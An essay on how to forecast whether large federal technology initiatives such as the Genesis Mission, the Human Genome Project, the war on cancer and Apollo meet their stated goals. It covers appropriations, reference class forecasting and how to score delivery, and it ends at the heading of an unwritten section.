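# What Predicts Whether Large Federal Technology Initiatives Deliver on Their Stated Goals

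## Presidential technology initiatives and how to forecast them

A federal technology initiative is a named program through which a president or Congress directs one or more agencies toward a public goal in science or technology. Examples include the Apollo moon program and the campaign against cancer that Richard Nixon and Congress began in 1971. An initiative's stated goal is the result that the president or Congress set out in the founding order, statute or launch speech. Agencies have met some of these goals on time, met others years late and quietly dropped others, and some goals are too vague to check. A forecaster has to predict the outcome on launch day, when there are no results yet and nearly everything written about the program comes from its supporters.

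The current example is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy (2025) announced that the mission would use artificial intelligence to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That was still the goal a year later, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), an interview with Darío Gil, the under secretary of energy who leads the effort.

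### Orders, statutes and money

Presidents often start an initiative with an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), Trump gave the secretary of energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version of a shared computing platform, and a year to submit a progress report. The order includes the standard qualification that agencies will carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025), a president cannot create new funding or legal authority by order, so the work begins with the money and authority agencies already have.

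The limit comes from the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates a program or lets an agency run one, and it often names a sum. An appropriation is the law, normally annual, that provides the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that the sum in an authorization is a ceiling under House and Senate rules. Congress may later provide less, or nothing, even where the authorizing law says "not less than" a certain amount.

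Congress can also fund a program that it never authorized. If no member raises a successful objection on the floor, the appropriation counts as its own authorization. Under House practice, by contrast, an executive order does not authorize spending unless a statute gives the president the power to issue it.

Congress can also put money into other laws, so funding that suits an initiative may exist before the initiative does. In the 2025 budget reconciliation law, passed months before the Genesis order, Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million through September 2026 for work on AI models. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that the department's tasks under the order fit that money well, although the order does not mention it. Cases like this make it hard to say how much money an initiative has. The useful category is dedicated funding, meaning money that Congress appropriates for the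 initiative itself. It excludes existing programs that an agency relabels as part of the initiative.

### One program, one budget year

Suppose a president signs an order in November 2025 creating a Battery Mission at the Department of Energy to halve the cost of batteries in ten years. The program is imaginary, but the example follows the real calendar for fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027. Department officials want $200 million.

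They must first persuade the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request. The request is due on the first Monday in February, but Trump sent this one on April 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The department then sends Congress a detailed justification. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the stages that follow. The House and the Senate each have 12 appropriations subcommittees, one for each annual spending bill, and the Energy and Water subcommittees handle the Department of Energy. Each subcommittee holds hearings, its chair drafts a bill, and the subcommittee and then the full committee amend it before it goes to the floor. The two chambers settle their differences and the president signs the result.

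Funding for the Battery Mission can drop to zero at any of these points. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed shifting $1.2 billion to a new office in the Department of Energy. House appropriators left that office unfunded, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

This process is supposed to end by October 1. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has finished every regular appropriations bill on time in only four years, most recently for fiscal 1997. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reported that on September 1, 2026, none of the 12 bills had cleared Congress and only three had passed the House. Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, through December 11.

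A continuing resolution is close to the worst outcome for a new program short of cancellation. Agencies generally spend at the previous year's rate for the period it covers, so an established program that had $100 million last year can spend roughly $20 million in the 72 days from October 1 through December 11. The Battery Mission had no funding last year, so it gets none under this formula. Most continuing resolutions also bar agencies from starting new programs or activities. Congress can make an exception for a particular program, called an "anomaly", but competition for these is stiff. The White House's list for the next stopgap included more defense money, the Golden Dome missile defense system and wildfire suppression, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

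Trapnell also reported, on November 30, that another continuing resolution was the most likely next step. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected it to last until February or March. If he is right, the Battery Mission will be about 16 months old before it can receive its first appropriation. If Congress instead extends the stopgap for the whole fiscal year, nearly two years of the mission's ten-year goal will have passed. Officials can meanwhile write plans, hold workshops and put the mission's name on battery research already under way, but they cannot move money between appropriation accounts unless a law lets them. If a stopgap runs out with nothing to replace it, most of the department's operations must stop, as happened across much of the government for 43 days in 2025.

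A continuing resolution can also protect old programs from a president who wants to cut them. Smith notes that one kept NASA at its 2026 level of $24.4 billion, when the administration had asked for only $18.8 billion. So a forecaster should treat a continuing resolution as bad news for a program in its first year but quite possibly good news for one in its tenth.

### Who does what

Two White House offices oversee federal research. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and leads coordination between agencies, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) controls what goes into the budget request. They do not always share the work equally. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) examined a supercomputing initiative whose council was co-chaired by the directors of both offices, but OMB told the auditors that it had deferred to OSTP on policy.

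The president's science adviser coordinates federal agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. Its members can agree on plans and guidance, but each agency's money stays in its own appropriation. The lead agency is answerable for the initiative, or for one of its objectives, and has the staff, laboratories and contracts. In the Genesis Mission, the secretary of energy runs the program, while the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership" and coordinates other agencies through the council. Sokhansanj and Arnold read the mission's executive order as binding only the Department of Energy to specific actions, which makes other agencies' participation more of an aspiration.

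The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the executive branch, audits federal programs for Congress. It may investigate any matter related to the receipt and use of public money, though the executive branch does not treat its legal opinions as binding. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private nonprofits chartered by Congress that assemble expert panels to advise the government on scientific questions. Either can provide an independent evaluation, meaning one by a body that neither runs the initiative nor depends on its budget. The annual Genesis report is not an independent evaluation, because the secretary of energy writes it and sends it to the president through the science adviser and OMB.

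### GAO's six characteristics

GAO has a standard list of what a national strategy should contain, and its auditors apply the list to technology initiatives. It comes from an unexpected place. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published seven national strategies that dealt with terrorism, and a House subcommittee asked GAO what an effective strategy looks like and whether these qualified. The answer came in testimony on February 3, 2004, by Yim (2004), in *Combating Terrorism*. The six characteristics are:

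1. Purpose, scope and methodology: why officials wrote the strategy, what it covers and how they developed it.
2. Problem definition and risk assessment: which national problems and threats it is meant to address.
3. Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures: the results officials want, the steps toward them, and the milestones and measures for judging progress.
4. Resources, investments and risk management: what the strategy will cost, where the money will come from and where it should go first.
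5. Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination: who will carry it out and how they will work together.
6. Integration and implementation: how it fits with other strategies and with the plans of the people below who must act on it.

None of the seven strategies fully covered the fourth or sixth characteristic. All seven only partly covered the third, since they had goals but generally lacked priorities, milestones or measures. GAO's 2021 review of the supercomputing initiative found a similar weakness in a science plan, which gave little detail on resources or on how anyone would monitor progress.

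Forecasters have reason to be cautious about treating GAO's six characteristics as a checklist for success, because GAO did not choose them by comparing strategies that worked with strategies that failed. Yim's team found no accepted standard, so they went through statutes, OMB guidance, the 1993 law on agency performance, reports of national commissions and GAO's own earlier work, and kept the features that had official backing or came up often. That is a sensible way to find out what informed people think a strategy needs. The scoring is also generous, because a strategy "addresses" a characteristic if it mentions every element, however vaguely. GAO's marks therefore rate the document, and whether better documents go with better delivery would have to be checked against the historical record.

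### The outside view

The standard method for using that record comes from psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a high school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After a year of good progress, he asked everyone to estimate privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert, who had given an estimate close to two years a few minutes earlier, said that about 40 percent had never finished and that no team he could think of had finished in less than seven years. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it.

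The team's first estimates were an inside view, a forecast based on the project's own plan, its progress so far and the skills of its people. The expert's figures were an outside view. A forecaster taking an outside view picks a reference class of comparable past cases and starts with the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, then adjusts for what is special about the current case. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's figures a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds instead.

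Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique, so they neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. A plan describes only the path on which things go right. It can fall short even when every judgment behind it is reasonable. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 percent.

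Plans can also be too optimistic because sponsors deliberately overstate what a program will do. Modest goals attract neither headlines nor money, so a president launching an initiative has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The outside view helps whether the sponsor is mistaken or exaggerating, because it relies on past results, which don't depend on the sponsor's motives. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, presents this idea as a method called reference class forecasting. He quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use it alongside traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects.

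The weak point of reference class forecasting is the choice of class. The Genesis Mission could be grouped with federal computing initiatives, with presidential science goals that have ten-year deadlines, or with the Department of Energy's large construction projects, for which there are long records of cost and delay. Each class would give a different base rate, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. A narrow class contains cases that resemble the new one, but too few of them. With fewer than 20 cases, moving one from success to failure shifts the rate by more than five percentage points. A broader class solves that problem by including less similar cases. The best a forecaster can do is choose the class before looking at the outcomes and report how the forecast changes under another reasonable choice. It also helps to use the term "outside view" strictly, because a loose analogy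 does not supply a base rate. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*, an entry on a forum devoted to reasoning, notes that the term's possible meaning has spread beyond reference class forecasting.

Adjusting the base rate for a particular initiative also requires evidence. If 8 of 20 past initiatives met their goals, the base rate is 40 percent. If 10 of the 20 had steady funding and 6 of those succeeded, compared with 2 of the other 10, the forecast for a new initiative with steady funding should be closer to 60 percent. Raising the forecast again for good coordination may count the same advantage twice, since programs with steady funding may find it easier to coordinate.

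Five features are plausible candidates for this kind of test:

- The kind of goal. A laboratory either has a computer of the promised speed or it does not. A doubling of scientific productivity depends on thousands of researchers outside the program, and on agreement about how to measure it.
- Funding continuity: whether Congress provides dedicated funding and keeps providing it through stopgaps and changes of president.
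- Coordination between agencies that have their own budgets and missions.
- Progress reporting: whether officials regularly publish how far they have come against the stated goal.
- Independent evaluation by a body such as GAO or the National Academies.

A feature can predict delivery without causing it. For instance, members of Congress may ask GAO to audit programs that already worry them, in which case audits would be associated with failure even if they didn't contribute to it. A forecaster can also use only information available on the day of the forecast. At launch, the kind of goal is known from the announcement, but the forecaster has to predict whether appropriations will stay steady for ten years, starting from how often Congress has kept funding similar programs.

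## What it means to deliver on a stated goal

To count how many past initiatives succeeded, a forecaster needs a rule for deciding which ones did. An initiative has delivered if the result that the president or Congress promised at launch has come about. There are five possible scores:

- Met on time: the result existed by the deadline.
- Met late: the result came after the deadline.
- Not met: the deadline has passed, or the program has ended, without the result.
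- Not yet due: the deadline is still ahead and the result has not arrived.
- Not checkable: no public evidence could settle the question.

A useful test for the last category is whether two people who disagreed on launch day about the outcome could have written a bet that specified what counts as success and by when. All scores are as of December 2026, and "not met" can later change to "met late".

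A program should be scored against the goal stated at launch, even if officials later changed it. Agencies often do well to revise goals as they learn what they can do, but a scorer who accepts every revision will find that almost every program succeeded. The original goal is also the only one a forecaster has on launch day.

Many goals have no date. If the first official plan gives an expected length, that length sets the deadline. If it gives neither a date nor a length, the goal counts as met on time whenever somebody reaches it, and as not met if the program ends first. Until one of these happens, the goal can't be checked, because the sponsors can always ask for more time.

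A comparative goal, such as the Genesis Mission's aim of doubling research productivity, also needs a baseline measured around the time of launch. Without one, nobody can tell whether productivity has doubled.

When a law and a speech promise different things for the same initiative, each promise is scored separately. The initiative's overall score is the score for the result its founders publicly gave as the reason for the program. Anyone who calculates a base rate should also report how many cases could not be checked, because leaving them out without saying so would reward sponsors for being vague.

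### Four kinds of goal

How hard a goal is to score depends mostly on its type. A technical threshold is a level of performance, such as a computer's speed, and one good test shows whether it was met. A product or dataset is something other people can inspect and use, such as a satellite or a map, and people usually disagree about whether it is complete. A social or economic outcome is a change in how people live or how an industry works, so scoring it requires figures from before and after. An input goal is a commitment of effort, such as a budget level or a number of trained people.

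Input goals are the easiest to check but the least informative. In its plan for a materials program, the Obama White House (2014) set 22 milestones, including one to strive for 50 percent more participating researchers by 2017. Agencies could meet that target by relabeling projects they already funded, without getting new materials to market any sooner.

One initiative can have several kinds of goals. The Human Genome Project, the American-led effort to read all of human DNA, had three in its first joint plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. The threshold was to cut the cost of sequencing (reading DNA in order) to 50 cents per base pair, the basic unit of DNA. The dataset was the complete human sequence, which was the headline goal, and the input was an assumed budget of about $200 million a year. The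 agencies also expected doctors to use the results to treat genetic diseases, but they left medical applications out of the project's immediate objectives. Those treatments are therefore a hoped-for benefit and do not affect the score.

### Value and credit

Whether a program met its stated goal is a narrower question than whether it was worth its cost. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate an entire human brain on a computer, ended in 2023 after ten years and €1 billion. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026) concludes that the project failed to reach its stated goal but led to significant advances in neuroscience. It therefore scores "not met", though a reasonable person could still think the money was well spent. Apollo met its goal of landing astronauts on the Moon on schedule, but the money might still have done more good elsewhere.

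Delivery is also separate from attribution, which is whether the program caused the result. Suppose the imaginary Battery Mission aims to halve battery costs by 2035, and costs halve because Chinese manufacturers build bigger factories. The goal is met on time, but the mission deserves little or no credit. Judging attribution requires estimating what would have happened without the program, which is much harder than checking a price.

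Someone deciding whether to fund a program needs to know how much it contributed to the result, but someone forecasting whether its goal will be met can ignore that question and should count everything outside the program that might help. People often confuse the two questions, usually to the program's advantage, since officials can claim credit for any good result in the field and blame outside events for any bad one.

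### The Human Genome Project

The genome project began with two agencies that wanted the same information for different reasons. According to NHGRI, the genome institute within NIH, the Department of Energy hoped to detect mutations that nuclear radiation might cause, while NIH wanted to understand biology to advance medicine. Congress gave both agencies dedicated funding in fiscal 1988, and they agreed that year on how to coordinate.

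NIH was responsible for most of the genetic map, which shows the order and spacing of markers that families inherit. It also studied simpler organisms and paid for most of the public databases. The Energy Department worked mainly through three of its national laboratories and brought expertise in engineering and computing. Both agencies made physical maps, which locate landmarks along the DNA itself, and they split some of this work by chromosome. NIH supported mapping of chromosomes 3, 4 and 18, and the Energy Department supported 16 and 19. Both funded separate, complementary work on six others.

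By 1990, scientists had sequenced slightly more than 5 million of the human genome's 3 billion base pairs, less than 0.2 percent. At $2 to $5 per base pair, sequencing the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, but the planned budget for the entire Human Genome Project was about $3 billion. NIH and the Energy Department therefore decided not to sequence whole human chromosomes until the price came down. They expected the project to take at least 15 years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Major Events in the U.S. Human Genome Project and Related Projects* gives October 1990 as the formal start, which makes 2005 the deadline.

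On April 14, 2003, the international consortium carrying out the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished "more than two years ahead of schedule", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Human genome project*. But the target had changed along the way, and by the end it was to sequence 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome to 99.99 percent accuracy. The consortium had finished 99 percent of that part. About 8 percent of the whole genome was still missing. Most of the gaps were long, repetitive stretches, many of them near the centromeres, the pinched middle regions of chromosomes. The machines of the time read DNA in pieces too short to put such stretches in order.

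In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a gapless sequence of every human chromosome except the Y, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. The sequence added nearly 200 million base pairs, roughly the length of chromosome 3. The Y chromosome followed in 2023.

The Human Genome Project's 1990 goal was "the complete sequence of human DNA", which the plan put at about 3 billion base pairs. The goal is therefore scored "met late", by about 18 years. This may seem harsh, because a strict scorer in 2006 would have had to mark one of the most celebrated projects in biology "not met" when its data were already in daily use around the world. Most biologists in 2003 also thought the remaining regions were beyond the available technology and of little interest.

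Those are good reasons to call the project a success, but they concern its value rather than whether it met its stated goal. If planners can decide what "complete" means after finding out which parts are hard, the word no longer constrains them. If the planners had written "95 percent of the gene-containing part" in 1990, the project would be scored as "met on time". The sensible course is to keep the strict score, note that the project had covered about 92 percent of the genome by its deadline, and check whether counting it as "met on time" would change a base rate much.

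A project's description can change, however, without its goal changing. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project estimated that humans had about 100,000 genes and set out to locate all of them. In a later overview, DOE's *Human Genome Project*, the goal is to identify 20,000 to 25,000. Scientists had learned that there were fewer genes, but the goal was still to find them all.

It is harder to tell how much of the result to credit to the government, because it had a private competitor. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars. That October the public project adopted a new plan that moved its finish date up from 2005 to 2003. The two sides announced drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

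Without the federal program, a human sequence would probably still have arrived, but some years later and with restrictions on who could use it. Celera used the public project's data to assemble its own draft, and it planned to charge subscribers for access. The argument that the government hurried only because of Celera does have some force. The American agencies also share the credit with foreign partners, since the Sanger Centre in Britain produced about a third of the public sequence.

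### The war on cancer

In his State of the Union address in January 1971, Nixon asked Congress to add $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer" and compared it to splitting the atom and going to the Moon. In his May *Remarks About a Proposed National Cancer Program* (1971), he said the administration's bill would set up a "cancer cure program" within NIH. His language had become more careful by the time he signed the National Cancer Act on December 23. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's transcript, *Nixon signing NCA*, he spoke of a national commitment to the conquest of cancer, "to attempt to find a cure".

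The law itself was about organization and money. According to The Cancer Letter (2024), it gave the director of the National Cancer Institute the power to plan a national program and send a budget straight to the president, and it funded 15 new research centers and an international data bank. The Act also created a National Cancer Advisory Board and a three-member President's Cancer Panel. The Nixon Foundation's *Nixon Devotes Nationwide Effort to Finding Cancer Cure* (2015) gives the approved funding as $400 million for fiscal 1972, rising by $100 million a year through 1974, though Congress still had to appropriate the money.

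Under the rule, the war on cancer is judged by whether it produced a cure, because that was the goal Nixon gave the public. If the statute alone defined the goal, the program would easily count as a success, since the government set up the boards and centers.

The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States rose from about 200 per 100,000 people in 1971 to about 215 in 1991, then fell by roughly a third, to about 142 in 2022. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. Doctors can now cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukemia, but most people with pancreatic cancer still die within a year or two of diagnosis.

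Nixon never said which cancers he meant, how many patients had to survive or by when, so opponents of the program could fairly cite the 600,000 deaths as proof that it failed, and supporters could fairly cite the children who survive leukemia. Campaigners outside the government suggested a deadline of 1976, the country's 200th birthday, but neither the president nor Congress adopted it. Two people in 1971 could not have written a bet on "the conquest of cancer", so the goal is scored as not checkable. After 55 years, "not met" is also a fair score if the goal is read as "find a cure for cancer", and a forecaster should know which reading a base rate uses.

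Officials' later descriptions of the goal show why the first statement of it matters. About 20 years after the Act, Frank Rauscher, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, wrote that there was still far to go "in reaching our ultimate goal", according to the Cancer History Project. In a late-1990s fact sheet, *The 1971 National Cancer Act*, the institute described the legislators' original vision as a broad national program to speed up cancer research and its translation into treatment and prevention. It judged the vision "largely realized" by that standard. This is a defensible account of the statute, but it omits the goal of a cure.

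Much of the fall in deaths came from people giving up smoking, a trend that began before 1971 and owed a good deal to health warnings, taxes and restrictions on tobacco. Earlier detection and better treatment also helped, and federal research contributed to both. The Act may well have been worth its cost, but the death rate alone cannot show how much of the decline it caused.

### The Materials Genome Initiative

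President Barack Obama launched the Materials Genome Initiative, named after the Human Genome Project, on June 24, 2011. He wanted to help businesses "discover, develop, and deploy new materials twice as fast", according to *The First Five Years of the Materials Genome Initiative* (2016) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the agencies involved. The plan was to replace much of the trial and error in materials research with computer models and shared data.

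In the founding paper, *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), the National Science and Technology Council set the goal of cutting the development time for new materials by more than 50 percent and promised to do so "at a fraction of the cost". The council gave no deadline, did not specify the fraction, and left detailed benchmarks to later documents.

The council wrote that a new class of materials typically took about 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use, and that the lithium-ion battery took about 20. But the range is too wide to serve as a baseline. If new materials took ten years on average today, officials could cite the founding paper to report either that development time had halved or that it had not changed.

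The summary of the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative Strategic Plan* (2021) still lists faster development of materials at a fraction of the cost as the initiative's purpose, but it does not mention a factor of two. The plan's three five-year goals were to unify the tools and data, make better use of the data and train the workforce. An agency could achieve all three without knowing how long a new material takes to reach the market.

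The closest thing to a baseline is a NIST-commissioned study whose interview guide dates from February 2017. For *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure*, Scott, Walsh and colleagues (2018) interviewed more than 120 industry experts and estimated that a new material took an average of 10.2 years to reach the market. They projected that better data, models and standards could cut this to 6.6 years, a reduction of about 35 percent. They also projected that research spending per successful material could fall by 71 percent, partly because fewer projects would fail. By these estimates, even if the government had built everything the experts wanted, the initiative would have produced large savings but missed its goal for speed.

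These figures are not enough to determine whether the initiative met its goal. They are experts' estimates, and the 6.6 years is a projection. The 10.2 years describes the situation about six years after launch, so it would already include any progress the initiative had made. The result also depends on the baseline, since a drop to 6.6 years falls short of the goal when measured from 10.2 years but would be a 56 percent cut, enough to meet the goal, when measured from 15 years, the middle of the 2011 range.

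The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) reviewed the part of the initiative run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had spent more than $270 million on over 250 research teams. The committee found that the program had produced groundbreaking work and changed how universities train materials scientists, but that only around 10 percent of the projects from 2021 had a clear path toward manufacturing. None of the findings measures development time, and the committee treated developing materials "twice as fast" as a goal the program had yet to reach.

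In a later review, *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), two officials closely involved in the initiative, point to alloys for a Navy aircraft and for U.S. Mint coins that engineers developed in a fraction of the usual time. They add that the biggest successes came in fields such as metals, where scientists already had good theories and software, and that progress on the shared tools and data was uneven. These examples show that faster development is possible, but they cannot show that the average material now arrives twice as fast, because the officials chose successes rather than a sample.

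The score cannot be checked because there was no deadline and no usable starting measurement. The initiative could still have been a bargain, even though nobody can determine whether it met its goal. Scott and colleagues put the potential benefit of a complete set of tools and data at $123 billion to $270 billion a year. One percent of one year's benefit, at the lower figure, would roughly cover the $1 billion or so that federal agencies had invested by 2023. The benefit estimate is also a projection from interviews.

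The planners could have made the goal checkable with little effort. In 2011 they could have taken a sample of recently introduced materials, recorded when research on each began and when its first product went on sale, and set a date to repeat the measurement. Reviewers would then have known whether materials were reaching the market faster, though it would still have been hard to tell how much the initiative contributed, since companies were adopting computer modeling and machine learning anyway.

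## How the goal, the state of the technology and the customer affect delivery

A common explanation is that initiatives deliver when the goal has a clear endpoint, the technology is nearly within reach, and the government itself will use the result. In the Federation of American Scientists' account of successful moonshots, Mohsin calls the endpoint the "what" and the route to it the "how". The point about the user comes from work on energy policy. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan project, the Apollo program, and federal energy technology R&D programs*, compared the wartime atomic bomb project and the Moon landings with the energy programs that followed the oil crises of the 1970s, which most observers regard as less successful. Stine found that the earlier challenges were easier to turn into a concrete goal and that officials meant to use the technology differently.

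Apollo met all three conditions, but it is only one case, and an explanation based on a famous success will fit it. Each condition therefore needs its own argument and evidence.

### A clear endpoint

A clear endpoint helps managers decide what to leave out. In the 1960s NASA could turn down any work that did not help land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home. An official pursuing "energy independence" has no such test, because a new pipeline, a better battery and a lighter car all count as progress. A clear endpoint also lets voters and members of Congress see when a program fails, which makes it harder for a president to drop the goal quietly.

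But a clear endpoint is not enough. The Human Brain Project's leaders knew exactly what they wanted to simulate, and the project still fell short. In the 1960s Congress paid for work on a supersonic airliner, a goal about as clear as a Moon landing, but ended the program in 1971 before an aircraft had flown.

It is also hard to show that clear goals succeed more often than vague ones. The failure of a clear goal is obvious, but a vague goal that fails is usually classed as "not checkable", as the war on cancer was, and left out of the comparison. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a clear endpoint makes an initiative easier to score, but less confident that it makes delivery more likely.

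### Technology nearly within reach

If only engineering problems remain, a manager can list the tasks, estimate their costs and pay several teams to work at once. But nobody can schedule a discovery, and if the plan depends on one, extra money may only pay for more attempts.

The best data come from private industry. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the Department of Energy, examined 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada, most of which used some new technology. Thirty-four companies supplied confidential records, with about 400 items of data for each plant.

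The team had 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages of each project. They removed the effects of inflation, changes in the plant's planned output, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, then divided each estimate by the plant's final cost. A perfect estimate scored 1, and an estimate of half the final cost scored 0.5. Estimates from the early research stage averaged 0.49, and those from the end of detailed engineering averaged 0.93.

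Company officials often blamed inflation and regulators, but all the outside factors together accounted for only about a quarter of the shortfall. Three features explained 73 percent of the variation in the remaining error: the share of the plant's cost that went on technology nobody had used commercially, the trouble engineers had with impurities building up in the process, and how well the company had defined the project, including its site. The fuller version of the equation, which explained 83 percent, was:

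estimated cost ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297 × (percent of cost in unproven technology) − 0.0213 × (impurity score) − 0.0114 × (number of process steps) + 0.00111 × (percent of checklist items in the estimate) − 0.0401 × (definition score)

The impurity score ran from 0 to 5, and the definition score ran from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for an undefined one. If the process was still in research and development, the last coefficient was 0.0636 instead of 0.0401.

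For a plant with five process steps and one of the three checklist items in its estimate, the equation gives 1.02 if the plant uses only proven technology, has no impurity problems and is fully defined. The estimate is then about right. If instead half the cost is in unproven technology, the process is still in research, the impurity score is 3 and the definition score is 7, the equation gives 0.44, which means the plant would cost about two and a quarter times the estimate.

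New plants also produced less than their owners expected. Companies usually assumed that a plant would run at 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with performance records ran below 85 percent in the second half of their first year. Plants that processed solid materials averaged 49 percent, compared with 84 percent for plants that handled liquids and gases.

These were private companies spending their own money, so congressional politics cannot explain the errors. Similar errors also occur in government work. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) had already found that poor definition, changes of plan and technical novelty caused estimating errors in every type of system it covered.

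The 106 data points behind the 1981 results are not independent, because several estimates often came from the same plant, so the equation is less certain than it looks. The team also measured how well the equation fitted the plants they had used to build it, which is an easier test than predicting new ones. The most important limit is that the sample contained only completed plants, so the results show how novelty affects cost and output but give little evidence on whether a project gets finished. Cost and completion are connected in a government program, because when costs double Congress has to find the money, accept a delay or settle for less.

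### The government as customer

Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that Apollo and the Manhattan Project are poor models for climate policy because the government was in effect the only customer. Federal agencies designed, paid for and managed both projects, and the machines only had to work for a limited time, almost regardless of cost.

Clean energy technologies succeed only if power companies, carmakers and farmers around the world adopt them. These buyers already own equipment that works, and they know what it costs to run. The first version of a new technology is usually expensive and unreliable, and it improves mainly as people use it, so buyers have good reason to wait even though waiting slows its improvement. Fossil fuel prices leave out the damage from emissions, which weakens demand for substitutes. Replacing an existing industry also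 hurts people with political influence.

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) studied six federal programs with commercial aims: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses), solar cells and synthetic fuels. Cohen told Michaud in an interview (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that only the satellites had clearly paid off. Cohen counted solar cells as a technical success without much of an industry and called the other four failures, meaning that officials learned a project probably would not work and did not change course.

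The clearest example is the breeder reactor, whose planners in the 1960s expected electricity demand to grow quickly, uranium to be scarce and the ordinary nuclear industry to boom. By about 1975 none of this was still true, but the government kept trying for another eight years to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee. As the plant's estimated cost grew, officials cut research on breeder technology to help pay for it. Congress stopped funding the plant in 1983, and it was never built.

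Cohen's explanation is that the project had subcontractors all over the country, so many members of Congress had jobs to protect. Cohen added that scientists learn to propose big projects because small ones are easier to cancel. Supporters also have a reason to hide bad news. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* points out that they may fear opponents will use one failed project as evidence against the whole program. Politics can also end useful work too early. When oil prices fell, Cohen said, money for alternative energy "dropped like a rock". A program's survival is therefore not a sign of progress, since one with contracts in many states may last for years without getting closer to its goal.

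The four failures among the six programs are weaker evidence against commercial programs than they seem, because six is a small number and the economists did not choose the programs at random. The cases also do not fit the customer argument neatly. Private companies and foreign telephone authorities were major customers for communications satellites, the one clear success. The shuttle failed even though its main customer was the government. Solar cells look more successful today than they did when the economists judged them, because solar panels have become a huge industry, helped by subsidies such as the ones Germany paid for rooftop panels.

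Government use doesn't guarantee delivery either. The Department of Energy was usually its own customer when it bought large facilities. According to Government Executive's *Contract Reform Is Risky Business* (1999), GAO found that the department had undertaken 80 major acquisitions between 1980 and 1996. It had cancelled 31 of them, after spending more than $10 billion, and completed 15, many of them late and over budget. It therefore completed 33 percent of the 46 projects that had ended. Some of the cancelled projects may have lost their purpose when the Cold War ended, so the figure doesn't measure technical failure alone.

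Mowery and colleagues describe how the American military bought early computers and semiconductors at premium prices in the 1950s and 1960s, which gave manufacturers the experience to make them cheaper and more reliable. Civilian customers followed. Biomedical research had no such government purchasing program, but insurers paid for new treatments without worrying much about the cost. In all these fields, somebody was willing to buy the early versions. The government is the easiest such buyer to identify when an initiative launches, though a private or subsidized market can also provide early buyers.

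### Apollo

On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, and its crew came home four days later, so the goal counts as "met on time". The program cost about $25 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $20 billion.

In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts, and NASA did not fly a crew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968. NASA still met its deadline, partly because its planners had been aiming for an earlier date and partly because Congress had already paid for most of the equipment. It also helped that NASA flew its own spacecraft with its own astronauts, so nobody outside the agency had to adopt anything, and that the goal did not depend on the cost per trip.

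### The Strategic Computing Initiative

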